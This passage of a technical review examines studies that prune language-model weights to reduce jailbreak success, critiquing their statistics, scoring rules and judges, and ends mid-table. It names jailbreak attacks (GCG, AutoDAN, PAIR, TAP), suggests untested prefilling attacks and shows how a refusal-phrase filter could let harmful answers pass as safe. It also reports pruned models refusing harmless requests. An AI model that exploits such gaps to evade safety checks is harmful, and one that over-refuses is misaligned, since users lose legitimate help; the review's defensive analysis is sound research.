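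The matching peaks are weak evidence because there are only four sparsity levels, so two unrelated curves with one peak each would peak at the same level one time in four. Other measures of attention do not follow the refusal rate as closely. Entropy fell until 20% sparsity and then levelled off, while refusals dropped sharply. In the earlier version, Hasan and colleagues ranked the tokens that each token attended to and found that the task ranked higher in the pruned models, by a margin that kept growing with sparsity. On that measure, the model pruned to 30% attended to the harmful task more than any other model did, and it was also the least safe. The result also depended heavily on whether the template surrounded the task or came before it.

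Finally, Hasan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. They compared the intact model with the 20% pruned model on each bare task and on the same task inside the jailbreak templates, averaged over all ten templates. When the two models had similar perplexity on the bare tasks, the pruned model had higher perplexity on the templated versions. They interpret this as a heightened ability to detect jailbreak templates.

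The increase in perplexity on jailbreak prompts is not enough to show that the pruned model detects them. The pruned model also predicted Wikipedia articles about 3% worse than the intact model, so we would expect it to have some extra difficulty with any long text. To show a special sensitivity to jailbreaks, the increase would have to be larger than on harmless prompts of similar length and style, such as an innocent role-play. A prompt can also have high perplexity without the model refusing it. The analysis doesn't connect perplexity to refusal, for instance by showing that the prompts with the largest increase in perplexity were the ones that the pruned model newly refused.

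Light pruning may instead reduce jailbreaks by making the model worse at role-play, which would also fit most of the facts. LLaMA-2 Chat refuses in a few stock phrases that its safety training reinforced heavily. Playing an unusual character while carrying out a forbidden task is a more delicate skill, and it may depend more on weights that score low in importance on ordinary text. Light pruning would then damage this skill before it damaged refusal, and heavier pruning would damage both. Vicuna and Mistral would gain less because their refusals are weaker. This explanation is also untested, but unlike regularisation, it predicts that a lightly pruned model will also get worse at elaborate role-play with harmless content.

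One way to test the attention part of the regularisation account is to multiply the attention scores by a number slightly above 1 before the softmax, which concentrates attention without removing any weights. If refusals rose by about as much as they do with pruning, sharper attention would be a plausible cause of the gain. A second test is to prune only $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine where the attention in a layer goes. If most of the benefit came instead from pruning $W_V$ and $W_O$, a change in what the heads copy would be the likelier cause.

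## Pruning guided by a safety prompt

Wanda keeps the weights that matter most on its sample texts, whatever those texts are about. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, Li, Wang and Duan (2026) tried to keep the weights that matter for refusing, by selecting those whose inputs become more active when the model reads a safety prompt, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests. They designed the method for vision-language models (VLMs), which accept images as well as text, but also tested it on LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna with the 2,250 jailbreak prompts that Hasan and colleagues wrote in 2024. They tested magnitude pruning and Wanda on the same prompts, which provides a second measurement of how ordinary pruning affects jailbreak vulnerability.

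### The hypothesis

Li and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, images of alcohol, blood, cigarettes, guns, insulting gestures and knives, and asked it to describe each scene. Without a safety prompt, it complied almost every time. With one, it declined about 60% of the time. The prompt barely changed activations in the early layers, and sometimes lowered them. It raised activations in the middle and deep layers, with much larger increases in a small subset of units.

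They infer that a model's ability to answer safely is located in a sparse set of weights that is inactive during ordinary use, and call this the Safety Subnetwork Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, removing the other weights should strengthen the safety prompt's effect.

The activation shift is weak support, because any added instruction changes a model's activations. As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the pruning with a general prompt similar to "You are a helpful assistant." The Jaccard index of the two sets of pruned weights, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from roughly 50% to 75%. This means that between two thirds and six sevenths of the weights pruned with one prompt were also pruned with the other. With random selection, that share would be 20% at 20% sparsity and 50% at 50% sparsity. Most of the selection is therefore not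 specific to safety. A more direct test would be to remove the highest-scoring weights and check whether refusals disappear, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

### The scoring rule

The method runs the model on calibration examples twice, with and without the safety prompt. For each input $j$ of a weight matrix, it computes the change in squared norm:

$$S_j = \lVert A^{S}_j \rVert_2^2 - \lVert A^{NS}_j \rVert_2^2,$$

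where $A^{S}_j$ holds the input's activations with the safety prompt and $A^{NS}_j$ those without it. Each weight then gets the score

$$\mathrm{Score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \sqrt{\max(S_j, 0)},$$

and the method sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, without retraining. The number it removes is the sparsity times the number of columns, which implies a comparison within each row, as in Wanda.

The new rule can reverse Wanda's choices. Consider a row of four weights:

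| Weight | Norm without prompt | Norm with prompt | $S_j$ | New score | Wanda score without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 9 | −19 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

At 50% sparsity, Safety-Potential Pruning removes the top two weights and Wanda removes the bottom two.

In practice the two methods probably agree more often than this. If the prompt multiplies an input's norm by a factor $r_j > 1$, the score becomes

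$$\mathrm{Score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert A^{NS}_j \rVert_2 \cdot \sqrt{r_j^2 - 1}.$$

The first two factors together are the Wanda score, computed on the calibration examples without the safety prompt. An input that is always very active therefore keeps a high score even if the prompt increases its activity only slightly. This may explain how the pruned models keep much of their general ability.

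### Which weights the method removes

Li and colleagues describe the algorithm for "a weight matrix" and measure overlap "in each Transformer layer", but they never separate attention from MLP weights or report an attention-only result. None of the gains below can therefore be credited to attention in particular. Li and colleagues most likely pruned both types of weights, since they build on Wanda, which researchers normally apply to both. In that case, 50% sparsity removes about 3.2 billion weights from LLaMA-2 7B, including about 1.1 billion in the attention projections.

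Under this rule, any input that the safety prompt leaves unchanged or makes less active scores zero in every row. If such inputs make up a smaller share of the inputs than the target sparsity, the method disconnects them completely. The query, key and value projections read the same input vector, so they would all lose the same inputs. In the output projection, each LLaMA-2 head supplies 128 inputs. If the safety prompt made all 128 less active, the method would delete the head's whole block of $W_O$, which is equivalent to masking the head.

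If the share of inputs with a zero score exceeds the target sparsity, the published rule does not determine which of their weights to remove. This could easily happen in the early layers, where the prompt has little effect.

### Attacks on vision-language models

Li and colleagues used three sets of harmful prompts. FigStep has 500 requests written as text inside an image. MM-SafetyBench pairs questions with generated pictures that include a harmful phrase, and the small version of JailbreakV-28K has 280 text and image jailbreaks. LLaMA Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The defence success rate (DSR) is the share of safe answers, so it equals 100% minus the attack success rate. These are the averages over the three sets, with the safety prompt in use except in the first column of figures:

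| Model | Intact, no prompt | Intact | Wanda 20% | New method 20% | Wanda 50% | New method 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 64.4 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 83.9 | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 72.7 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.3 | 90.6 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 99.2 |

The safety prompt helped more than pruning in every model. At 20% sparsity, only LLaVA improved by more than about a point over the prompt alone, and almost all of its gain came from FigStep, where DSR rose from 82% to 99%. At 50%, the new method clearly beat Wanda on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. It had no such advantage in the smaller and larger models that Li and colleagues tried. SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each one removed, did better on a 2-billion-parameter model (86.0% against 83.2%), and Wanda came within about two points of the new method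 on a 13-billion-parameter one.

Results with the general prompt show that a high DSR at 50% sparsity can be misleading. Pruning LLaVA with this prompt gave a DSR of 100% on FigStep, against 89.2% with the safety prompt. But accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, was 47.5% with the general prompt and 57.5% with the safety prompt. Both pruned versions of Qwen2-VL blocked every FigStep attack, but TextVQA accuracy was 68.9% with the general prompt and 81.4% with the safety prompt. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the general prompt's safety gains at 50% are largely a side effect of damage to the model. At that sparsity, the safety prompt therefore helped mainly by preserving utility, while at 20% it also gave better safety scores.

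Wanda's drop on LLaVA fits a finding by Li, Yi and colleagues, who applied Wanda to six models in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) and observed that pruning often makes VLMs less safe. They suspect that such pruning removes weights important for safety because those weights contribute little to ordinary tasks.

### LLaMA-2 and Vicuna on the 2024 prompts

For the text models, Li and colleagues report DSR with and without the safety prompt, and accuracy on two utility tests. RTE asks whether one sentence follows from another, so guessing scores about 50%. OpenBookQA has science questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B Chat:

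| Method | Sparsity | DSR, no prompt | DSR, safety prompt | RTE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 69.6 | 90.2 | 69.7 | 33.2 |
| Magnitude | 20% | 71.2 | 91.7 | 67.5 | 33.6 |
| SparseGPT | 20% | 74.3 | 94.7 | 70.0 | 35.2 |
| Wanda | 20% | 72.0 | 94.4 | 68.6 | 35.0 |
| Safety-Potential | 20% | 75.1 | 93.9 | 68.2 | 34.0 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 75.3 | 98.4 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 73.4 | 93.6 | 63.5 | 30.0 |
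| Wanda | 50% | 75.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 | 29.4 |
| Safety-Potential | 50% | 91.6 | 99.3 | 66.9 | 28.8 |

And for Vicuna 7B v1.5:

| Method | Sparsity | DSR, no prompt | DSR, safety prompt | RTE | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0% | 5.4 | 13.0 | 63.9 | 33.0 |
| Magnitude | 20% | 5.5 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 33.6 |
| SparseGPT | 20% | 5.3 | 14.8 | 69.3 | 33.6 |
| Wanda | 20% | 5.4 | 12.1 | 70.3 | 33.6 |
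| Safety-Potential | 20% | 5.4 | 10.8 | 65.3 | 33.8 |
| Magnitude | 50% | 3.1 | 13.2 | 61.0 | 22.6 |
| SparseGPT | 50% | 3.1 | 12.9 | 55.2 | 30.4 |
| Wanda | 50% | 1.7 | 13.7 | 55.6 | 29.4 |
| Safety-Potential | 50% | 6.3 | 8.2 | 63.2 | 27.6 |

### Ordinary pruning at 50% sparsity

Ordinary pruning at 50% raised LLaMA-2's DSR by four to six points without the safety prompt and by three to eight points with it. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result, in which LLaMA-2 already refused less often at 30% pruning than the intact model did. The choice of judge could explain the difference, because muddled answers counted as successful jailbreaks in 2024, while LLaMA Guard 2 would probably not label them unsafe.

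The utility scores make it plausible that some of the "defended" prompts merely received broken answers. Among the three ordinary methods at 50%, magnitude pruning lowered RTE accuracy most and had the highest DSR, while SparseGPT lowered it least and had the lowest DSR, though three methods are not many. On Vicuna, ordinary pruning at 50% reduced the DSR from 5.4% to between 1.7% and 3.1% without the safety prompt and made almost no difference with it. The two tables don't show that heavy ordinary pruning makes a model safer.

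(Li and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as evidence that magnitude pruning makes models less safe, which misstates both its method and its main result.)

### How much the choice of weights matters

At 20% sparsity, the choice of which weights to prune hardly mattered. Without the safety prompt, the new method beat SparseGPT by 0.8 points on LLaMA-2, a difference that could be due to chance with 2,250 prompts. With the prompt, the setting Li and colleagues designed it for, the method did slightly worse than both SparseGPT and Wanda.

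At 50%, Safety-Potential Pruning reached 91.6% without a safety prompt, 16 points above Wanda, although both removed the same share of weights. It also had the highest RTE score of the four methods, so general damage probably doesn't explain its lead. This is the paper's best evidence that targeting the right weights can reduce jailbreaks in a text model.

This result needs some caution. Li and colleagues do not say which texts they used to calibrate the text models, which could not have used the VLMs' calibration images. The choice of calibration data mattered in their VLM experiments, where examples from MM-SafetyBench gave high DSR on that same benchmark but made the outcome more sensitive to sparsity. When they repeated the pruning of Qwen2-VL six times with different samples, the results also varied much more at 50% sparsity than at 20%. They do not report this variation for LLaMA-2.

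The 91.6% is also close to the 90.2% that the intact model reached with a safety prompt alone, and the 1.4-point difference is again within chance. Combining pruning with the prompt did best, at 99.3%. Pruning lowered LLaMA-2's score by about three points on RTE, which could be noise in a test of 277 questions, and by 4.4 points on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA loss reduced the model's margin over guessing from 8.2 points to 3.8, though Li and colleagues call both losses small.

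Over-refusal is a bigger gap, because Li and colleagues tested safety only on harmful requests. The safety prompt tells the model to apologise and decline whenever the input contains potentially distressing material, including any depiction of alcohol or weapons. Such prompts make models more prone to refuse even harmless requests, according to *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. Pruning the weights that respond least to this prompt may make the model behave as if the prompt were always present, which would explain why the largest gain came without it. The pruned model might then refuse a question about cocktails. RTE and OpenBookQA would not reveal this problem, because researchers usually score them by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model that refused every open question could still do well.

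### Vicuna gains nothing useful

At 50% sparsity, the new method raised Vicuna's DSR from 5.4% to 6.3%, or by about 20 of the 2,250 prompts. The pruned model still gave unsafe answers to nearly 94% of the prompts. With the safety prompt, pruning lowered DSR from 13.0% to 8.2%, so the model defended against over 100 fewer prompts, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Although it covers only one pair of models, this comparison supports the 2024 conclusion that pruning helps only models with substantial safety training. It is also cleaner than the comparison Hasan and colleagues could make, because Vicuna v1.5 and LLaMA-2 Chat come from the same base model, so they share an architecture and differ mainly in their later training. The new method also lowered their OpenBookQA scores by similar amounts. Evidently, the method amplified refusal behavior that LLaMA-2 already had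 and Vicuna mostly lacked.

### Differences from the 2024 experiment

The only sparsity level the two studies share is 20%. Even at that level, the main 2024 results come from pruning attention alone, while Li and colleagues probably pruned the MLP layers as well. They also used Vicuna v1.5 instead of 1.3, left out the text-only Mistral, and used a different judge.

The closest comparison between the two studies is Wanda pruning of LLaMA-2 at 20% sparsity across all layers. The earlier version of the 2024 paper shows a gain of 6.4 points in refusals, and Li and colleagues found a gain of 2.4 points in safe answers, from 69.6% to 72.0%. The results agree in direction, but the standard error of the 2.4-point gain would be about 1.4 points even if the 2,250 prompts were independent. No one in either study repeated the attention-only gain of 8.5 points on a second set of prompts or with a second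 judge.

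## Searching every projection for weights behind unsafe answers

Pruning low-importance attention weights did almost nothing to reduce jailbreak vulnerability in Mistral Instruct v0.2 in 2024. In April 2026, Si and colleagues removed fewer weights from the same model and reduced its unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17%. They looked for weights that are more active when the model gives an unsafe answer than when it gives a safe one. They searched both attention and MLP layers, and the only attention weights they removed were in output projections.

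The name "unsafe tickets" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can perform nearly as well as the whole. Si and colleagues suppose that a model acquires sparse subnetworks for harmful answers during its initial training, and that later safety training leaves them in place. Safety training would then only teach the model to prefer other answers, while pruning could remove the subnetworks that produce the harmful ones.

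### Sampling the model's own answers

Si and colleagues calibrated on answers from the model they wanted to prune. A prompt labelled unsafe in a public dataset may not get an unsafe answer from that model, and then it gives no information about the weights behind such answers. They sent the model harmful prompts from the dataset published with circuit breaking, stopped each answer after 50 tokens, and labelled the answers using Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier.

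They then grouped the safe answers into 32 clusters of similar meaning, did the same for the unsafe answers, and took 32 representative examples of each kind. At most 3,200 tokens of text therefore determine which weights the method removes.

### Scoring weights on the answer alone

The next step computes a Wanda score for every weight, once on the unsafe answers and once on the safe ones. The input norms include only the answer's tokens. This is because unsafe behaviour appears only when the model writes, and the model processes a harmful prompt in much the same way whether it goes on to refuse or comply. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had already restricted the score to responses.

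If $S^u_{ij}$ is a weight's score on unsafe answers and $S^s_{ij}$ its score on safe ones, its contrastive score is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{S^u_{ij}}{S^s_{ij} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The ratio has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. Each score is the weight's absolute value times an input norm, as Sun and colleagues defined it, so the weight itself almost cancels:

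$$I_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X^u_j\rVert_2}{|W_{ij}|\,\lVert X^s_j\rVert_2 + \epsilon} \approx \frac{\lVert X^u_j\rVert_2}{\lVert X^s_j\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose an input has a norm of 3 on unsafe answers and 2 on safe ones. A weight of 0.5 that reads this input gets a ratio of 1.5, and so does a weight of −0.01. All the weights that read the same input rank together, so removing the top 10% of a matrix disconnects about 10% of its inputs. (Si and colleagues print the formula with one norm per token instead of one per input. That version would give every weight in a matrix practically the same ratio, so it is probably a slip.)

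In Mistral-7B's output projections, 10% is about 410 of the 4,096 inputs. That is enough to mask three heads completely or to remove a few channels from every head. The paper does not report which happened.

### Choosing which matrix to prune

Si and colleagues treat each weight matrix in each layer as a separate component and prune one component at a time. To compare components, they standardise the ratios within each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then add up the top 10% of the standardised values. The component with the highest total is the first candidate.

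The greedy version of the search removes the top 10% of weights from that component, then repeats. This search took 455 seconds for Mistral-7B and needed 18 GB of memory, which a single consumer graphics card can provide.

Beam search explores more combinations. It first prunes each of the five highest-scoring components separately, which gives five models. It then recomputes the scores for each model and again prunes each of the five highest-scoring components separately, which gives up to 25 models. It keeps the five that do best on held-out answers and repeats the process with them. On Mistral-7B this took 41 minutes.

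The best models should predict safe answers well and unsafe answers badly. Si and colleagues write the criterion as

$$L = \mathrm{CE}_s - \mathrm{CE}_u,$$

where the cross-entropy losses $\mathrm{CE}_s$ and $\mathrm{CE}_u$ are high when the model finds the safe and unsafe answers unlikely. They state that they kept the models with the highest $L$. Taken literally, this would favour models that predict unsafe answers well and safe answers badly, the reverse of the aim. The results suggest that the code had the signs the right way round, but anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should check them.

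The search stops once it has removed at least 3% of the parameters. Si and colleagues then choose a final checkpoint by its unsafe rate on a set of harmful prompts and its utility on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations that they did not use in the final tests.

### Results on Mistral-7B

The tests used harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless requests that look suspicious from JailbreakBench, and ordinary tasks from MT-Bench. Gemma 3 27B, another language model, rated the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. For comparison, Si and colleagues tried three existing methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers; circuit breaking; and goal prioritisation, a long prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness.

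| Method | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breaking | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| One-pass pruning | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam search pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The reduction in unsafe answers is far too large to be due to chance. An error analysis in the appendix lists 137 unsafe answers before pruning and 7 after, which implies 600 answers in total, presumably three samples for each of 200 requests. All 7 remaining unsafe answers involved misinformation. On CatHarmfulQA, a second set of harmful questions, unsafe answers fell from 188 to 9.

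Over-refusal doubled. The percentages fit 300 answers, or three samples for each of 100 harmless requests, with refusals rising from 68 to 138. Even if the three samples for each request carry no more information than one, the increase of 23 points is more than three times its standard error. The pruned model therefore refuses nearly half of the harmless requests that look suspicious. (Other researchers have pruned models specifically to reduce over-refusal.)

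The utility score fell by 0.94 points on a ten-point scale, much more than with DPO, although the paper's abstract describes the loss as minimal. Goal prioritisation had slightly better utility than beam search pruning and produced no unsafe answers. However, it caused more over-refusal and added 775 tokens to the prompt, which more than doubled the response time on Mistral-7B. Pruning adds nothing to the prompt, so its clearest advantage over goal prioritisation is that the model needs less compute to run.

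One-pass pruning probably removed more than twice as many weights as beam search, and it removed them from different places, so its poor result does not show how much the search itself helped. Pruning random inputs in the matrices the search selected would have been a better control, but the paper has no random controls.

The method worked over a range of settings. In separate ablation tests, Si and colleagues varied the share of weights removed at each step, the length of the sample answers and the number of clusters:

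| Setting | Unsafe answers at each value |
|---|---|
| Share removed per step | 1%: 7.50%; 10%: 1.67%; 15%: 3.83%; 20%: 5.00% |
| Answer length in tokens | 25: 5.33%; 50: 2.17%; 100: 3.83% |
| Clusters | 32: 2.17%; 64: 2.50%; 128: 4.33%; 256: 7.00% |

Even the worst setting left far fewer unsafe answers than the intact model gave. But using more clusters, and therefore more calibration examples, surprisingly made the result worse. Si and colleagues suggest that very small clusters give less representative examples. The method may also depend more on the particular 64 examples than one would guess from the headline figure. If the researchers picked the best settings on HarmBench itself, which the paper does not rule out, 1.17% is somewhat optimistic.

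### Other models

Beam search pruning also reduced unsafe answers in every other model that Si and colleagues tried. These included Mistral-Nemo and Mistral-Small, which have about 12 and 23 billion weights, a version of Mistral-7B compressed to 8 bits per weight, and LLaVA, a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B. Each cell gives the value before and after pruning:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
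|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.33% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.83% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.83% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 17.1% → 1.96% | 17.0% → 26.3% | 7.88 → 6.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 8.00% → 0.67% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67% → 1.00% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
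| Llama-3-8B SimPO | 20.2% → 3.67% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Utility fell in all seven models, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. Over-refusal usually rose, though by only about eight points in the two larger Mistral models. Si and colleagues applied their settings to these two without further tuning, so the method does not need careful tuning for each model.

Llama 3 is an exception because pruning lowered both its unsafe answers and its over-refusal. The method therefore does not always work by making a model refuse more of everything. This version of Llama 3 had gone through SimPO, a form of preference fine-tuning that damaged its safety training. But its drop in utility was also the largest in the table, and some of the lower over-refusal may reflect a change in how the damaged model phrases its answers.

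Mistral-7B's gain weakens the view that pruning helps only models with strong safety training. But Mistral-7B already refused 55.7% of the HarmBench requests before pruning, so it had refusal behaviour for the method to strengthen. Every model in the table refused more often than Vicuna did on the 2024 jailbreak prompts, though the prompts differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Jailbreak attacks

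Attack success also fell in all four models that Si and colleagues attacked. These are the rates before and after beam search pruning:

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% → 17.5% | 45.7% → 0.67% | 54.0% → 21.8% | 51.2% → 13.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 51.0% → 25.0% | 39.2% → 14.7% | 26.0% → 7.50% | 29.5% → 6.67% |
| Gemma-7B | 25.8% → 9.50% | 11.8% → 2.33% | 16.5% → 9.00% | 9.00% → 3.17% |
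| Llama-3-8B SimPO | 58.2% → 23.3% | 65.5% → 10.2% | 68.2% → 43.0% | 45.0% → 29.8% |

On Mistral-7B, goal prioritisation resisted three of the attacks better than pruning did, with attack success rates of 0% for GCG, 8.33% for PAIR and 4.33% for TAP. AutoDAN succeeded 2.00% of the time, slightly more often than it did against pruning. Circuit breaking did well except against PAIR, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. Many of the circuit-breaking answers were random text, so Si and colleagues inspected them by hand, which means this baseline was judged differently from the others.

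These attacks may not have been adapted to the pruned models. The appendix describes each attack as aimed at "mistralai/Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2", the unpruned model. It gives generous settings for some of them, such as 500 optimisation steps for GCG and 100 mutation steps for AutoDAN, but doesn't state whether Si and colleagues reran the attacks after pruning.

The name in this description may refer only to the family of models under test, in which case Si and colleagues optimised a separate attack against each defended model. Or they may have optimised the prompts once, against the intact model, and reused them on the others. The table would then measure only how well those prompts transfer, which makes the large falls for GCG and AutoDAN hard to interpret.

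The PAIR and TAP tests were also limited because the same Mistral-7B checkpoint wrote the attack prompts, judged their success and served as the target. A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak attacker by current standards, and a stronger one might find more successful prompts against both the intact and the pruned model.

Si and colleagues also found that the pruned model predicted harmful prompts about as well as before, so it had not lost the ability to read them. Pruning made refusals more likely, and made the first token of an unsafe answer and certain later words, such as "nitroglycerin", much less likely.

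This pattern makes prefilling an obvious attack to try, but they did not test it. If much of the protection comes from the first token, prefilling might bypass that part. The lower probability of specific harmful words later in the answer would still provide some resistance, but only a prefilling test could show how much.

### What counts as a refusal

The unsafe rate can miss harmful answers. An answer counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard 4 flags it and it contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases. The list includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "As an" and the word "illegal". A harmful answer would therefore count as safe if it opened with "As an experienced locksmith" or gave full instructions after a warning that they are illegal.

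The filter could make the pruned model in particular look safer than it is. Pruning makes refusal wording more likely, so the pruned model might add warnings to harmful answers that the intact model would have given without them. Its measured unsafe rate would then fall even if the answers still contained the same harmful instructions.

The reported refusal rates limit how serious this problem could be. Refusals on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. If Si and colleagues counted refusals with the same list of phrases, which the paper does not state, answers without a refusal phrase fell from 44.3% to 6.8%. Even if all of those answers were harmful, the pruned model would still have improved greatly. Any hidden failures must then be among the 93.2% that contain a refusal phrase. Reading a hundred of them would show whether they are real refusals, but Si, Li and colleagues (2026) report in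 *Responsible NLP Checklist* that they used no human annotators.

The classifier, Llama Guard 4, also makes mistakes. In tests by Meta, its developer, it caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Si and colleagues found that it agreed with GPT-5 mini on 84% of answers. They do not report agreement separately for the intact and pruned models, and the 16% disagreement is large compared with an unsafe rate of about 1%.

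Llama Guard 4 also labelled the sample answers that determined which weights to remove. The method could therefore have removed mainly the kinds of harm this classifier recognises and left the kinds it misses. A judge that played no part in the pruning would give a fairer estimate. GPT-5 mini could have been that judge, but the paper reports only its rate of agreement.

Gemma 3's average quality rating for answers to the harmless but suspicious requests barely changed after pruning, from 7.71 to 7.73, even though refusals doubled. Some of these "refusals" may be helpful answers that contain a phrase such as "illegal", in which case the true over-refusal rate is lower than 46%. Or Gemma 3 may give polite refusals high marks. It rated goal prioritisation's answers to harmful requests 9.95 out of 10, and most of those were probably refusals, since none counted as unsafe. The ratings therefore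 can't show how many harmless requests the pruned model answered.

### Why the search chose output projections

In all three sizes of Mistral, the search removed weights only from the attention output projections and the second matrix of the MLP layer.

| Model | Matrices pruned | Output projections | Second MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 44 | 30 | 14 |
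| Mistral-Small | 64 | 43 | 21 |

Output projections make up about two thirds of the total in each case. Si and colleagues conclude that both kinds of matrix contribute significantly to unsafe behaviour. Both kinds are also the last matrices in their layers, so pruning them directly limits what a layer can contribute.

However, the scoring rule could hardly have selected key or value projections. The query, key and value projections in a layer share their inputs, and the weights nearly cancel out of the ratio, so all three get the same set of ratios and differ under the rule only in their size.

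A component's score is a sum over its top weights, so larger components can score higher. Mistral 7B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), which makes its key and value projections a quarter the size of its query and output projections. For standardised values, the top 10% can average at most $\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$, so a key or value projection with 4.2 million weights cannot score above about 1.26 million. An output projection whose ratios follow a normal distribution would score about 2.9 million. The absence of value projections from the results is therefore not evidence that they are unimportant for unsafe answers.

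Disconnecting an input of an output projection also discards one channel of a head's values. The finding is therefore best understood as evidence about what heads copy, which depends on both the value and output projections.

Comparing output projections with query projections is fairer because they are the same size in Mistral-7B. The search chose 18 output projections and no query projections, which suggests that the attention heads' output separates unsafe from safe answers more sharply than the layer's input does.

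Even this comparison needs care, because standardising removes the size of the differences. A matrix whose ratios range from 0.99 to 1.01 can outrank one whose ratios range from 0.5 to 2 if a larger share of its variation lies in the top 10%. The score therefore measures the shape of the distribution rather than the strength of the link with unsafe answers. Beam search tests how pruning affects actual losses, but only for the five highest-scoring components at each step, so it may never have tested query projections.

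### How much of the result belongs to attention

The output projections account for two thirds of the pruned matrices in Mistral-7B but a smaller share of the removed weights, because the MLP matrices are larger. By the dimensions in Jiang and colleagues, an output projection measures 4096 by 4096 and an MLP matrix 4096 by 14,336. If the search pruned each of the 27 matrices once, by 10%, it removed

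$$18 \times 0.1 \times 4096^2 \approx 30\text{ million}$$

weights from the output projections and

$$9 \times 0.1 \times 4096 \times 14336 \approx 53\text{ million}$$

from the MLP matrices. The output projections thus supplied about 30 of 83 million removed weights, or 36%. For comparison, pruning all of Mistral-7B's attention projections to 20% sparsity, as Hasan and colleagues did in 2024, removes about 270 million weights. The choice of weights evidently matters much more than their number.

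The total of 83 million is about 1.2% of the model's 7 billion weights, but Si and colleagues describe a stopping point of at least 3%. The final checkpoint may come from an earlier stage of the search, or the search may have pruned some matrices more than once. If it pruned some repeatedly, the share of attention weights could be quite different from 36%, depending on which ones.

Each matrix type's share of the removed weights does not show how much it contributed to the benefit. The 18 output projections might account for nearly all of the improvement, with the MLP matrices mostly reducing utility, or the reverse. The improvement might also depend on removing both types together, since beam search selected each matrix for its effect after others had already been removed.

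Si and colleagues never pruned the output projections alone. They had a list of the selected matrices, so they could have done this by restoring the nine MLP matrices to their original values. Neither this test nor one with only the MLP matrices pruned would require a new search. If the model with only the output projections pruned kept most of the resistance to freshly optimised jailbreaks, that would be strong evidence that pruning attention projections is enough.

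## Removing a very small set of weights that support harmful answers

Si and colleagues removed roughly 1% of Mistral-7B's weights to suppress unsafe answers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, removed about 0.0005%, which is some 40,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, and still cut harmful answers sharply under most of the jailbreaks they tried. They scored every weight separately, in attention and MLP layers alike. Their aim was to learn how a model organises its ability to write harmful text, and they present pruning as a probe of the model's internals rather than a finished defence. (A later revision of the paper calls the method B-TAP.)

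### A signed score for every weight

The score multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer:

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I_{ij}$. The score comes from SNIP, an older pruning method that Wei and colleagues adapted to language models in 2024, but they took its absolute value and Orgad and colleagues keep the sign. These invented weights show the difference:

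| Weight | Gradient | Score | Loss after removal | Harmful answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
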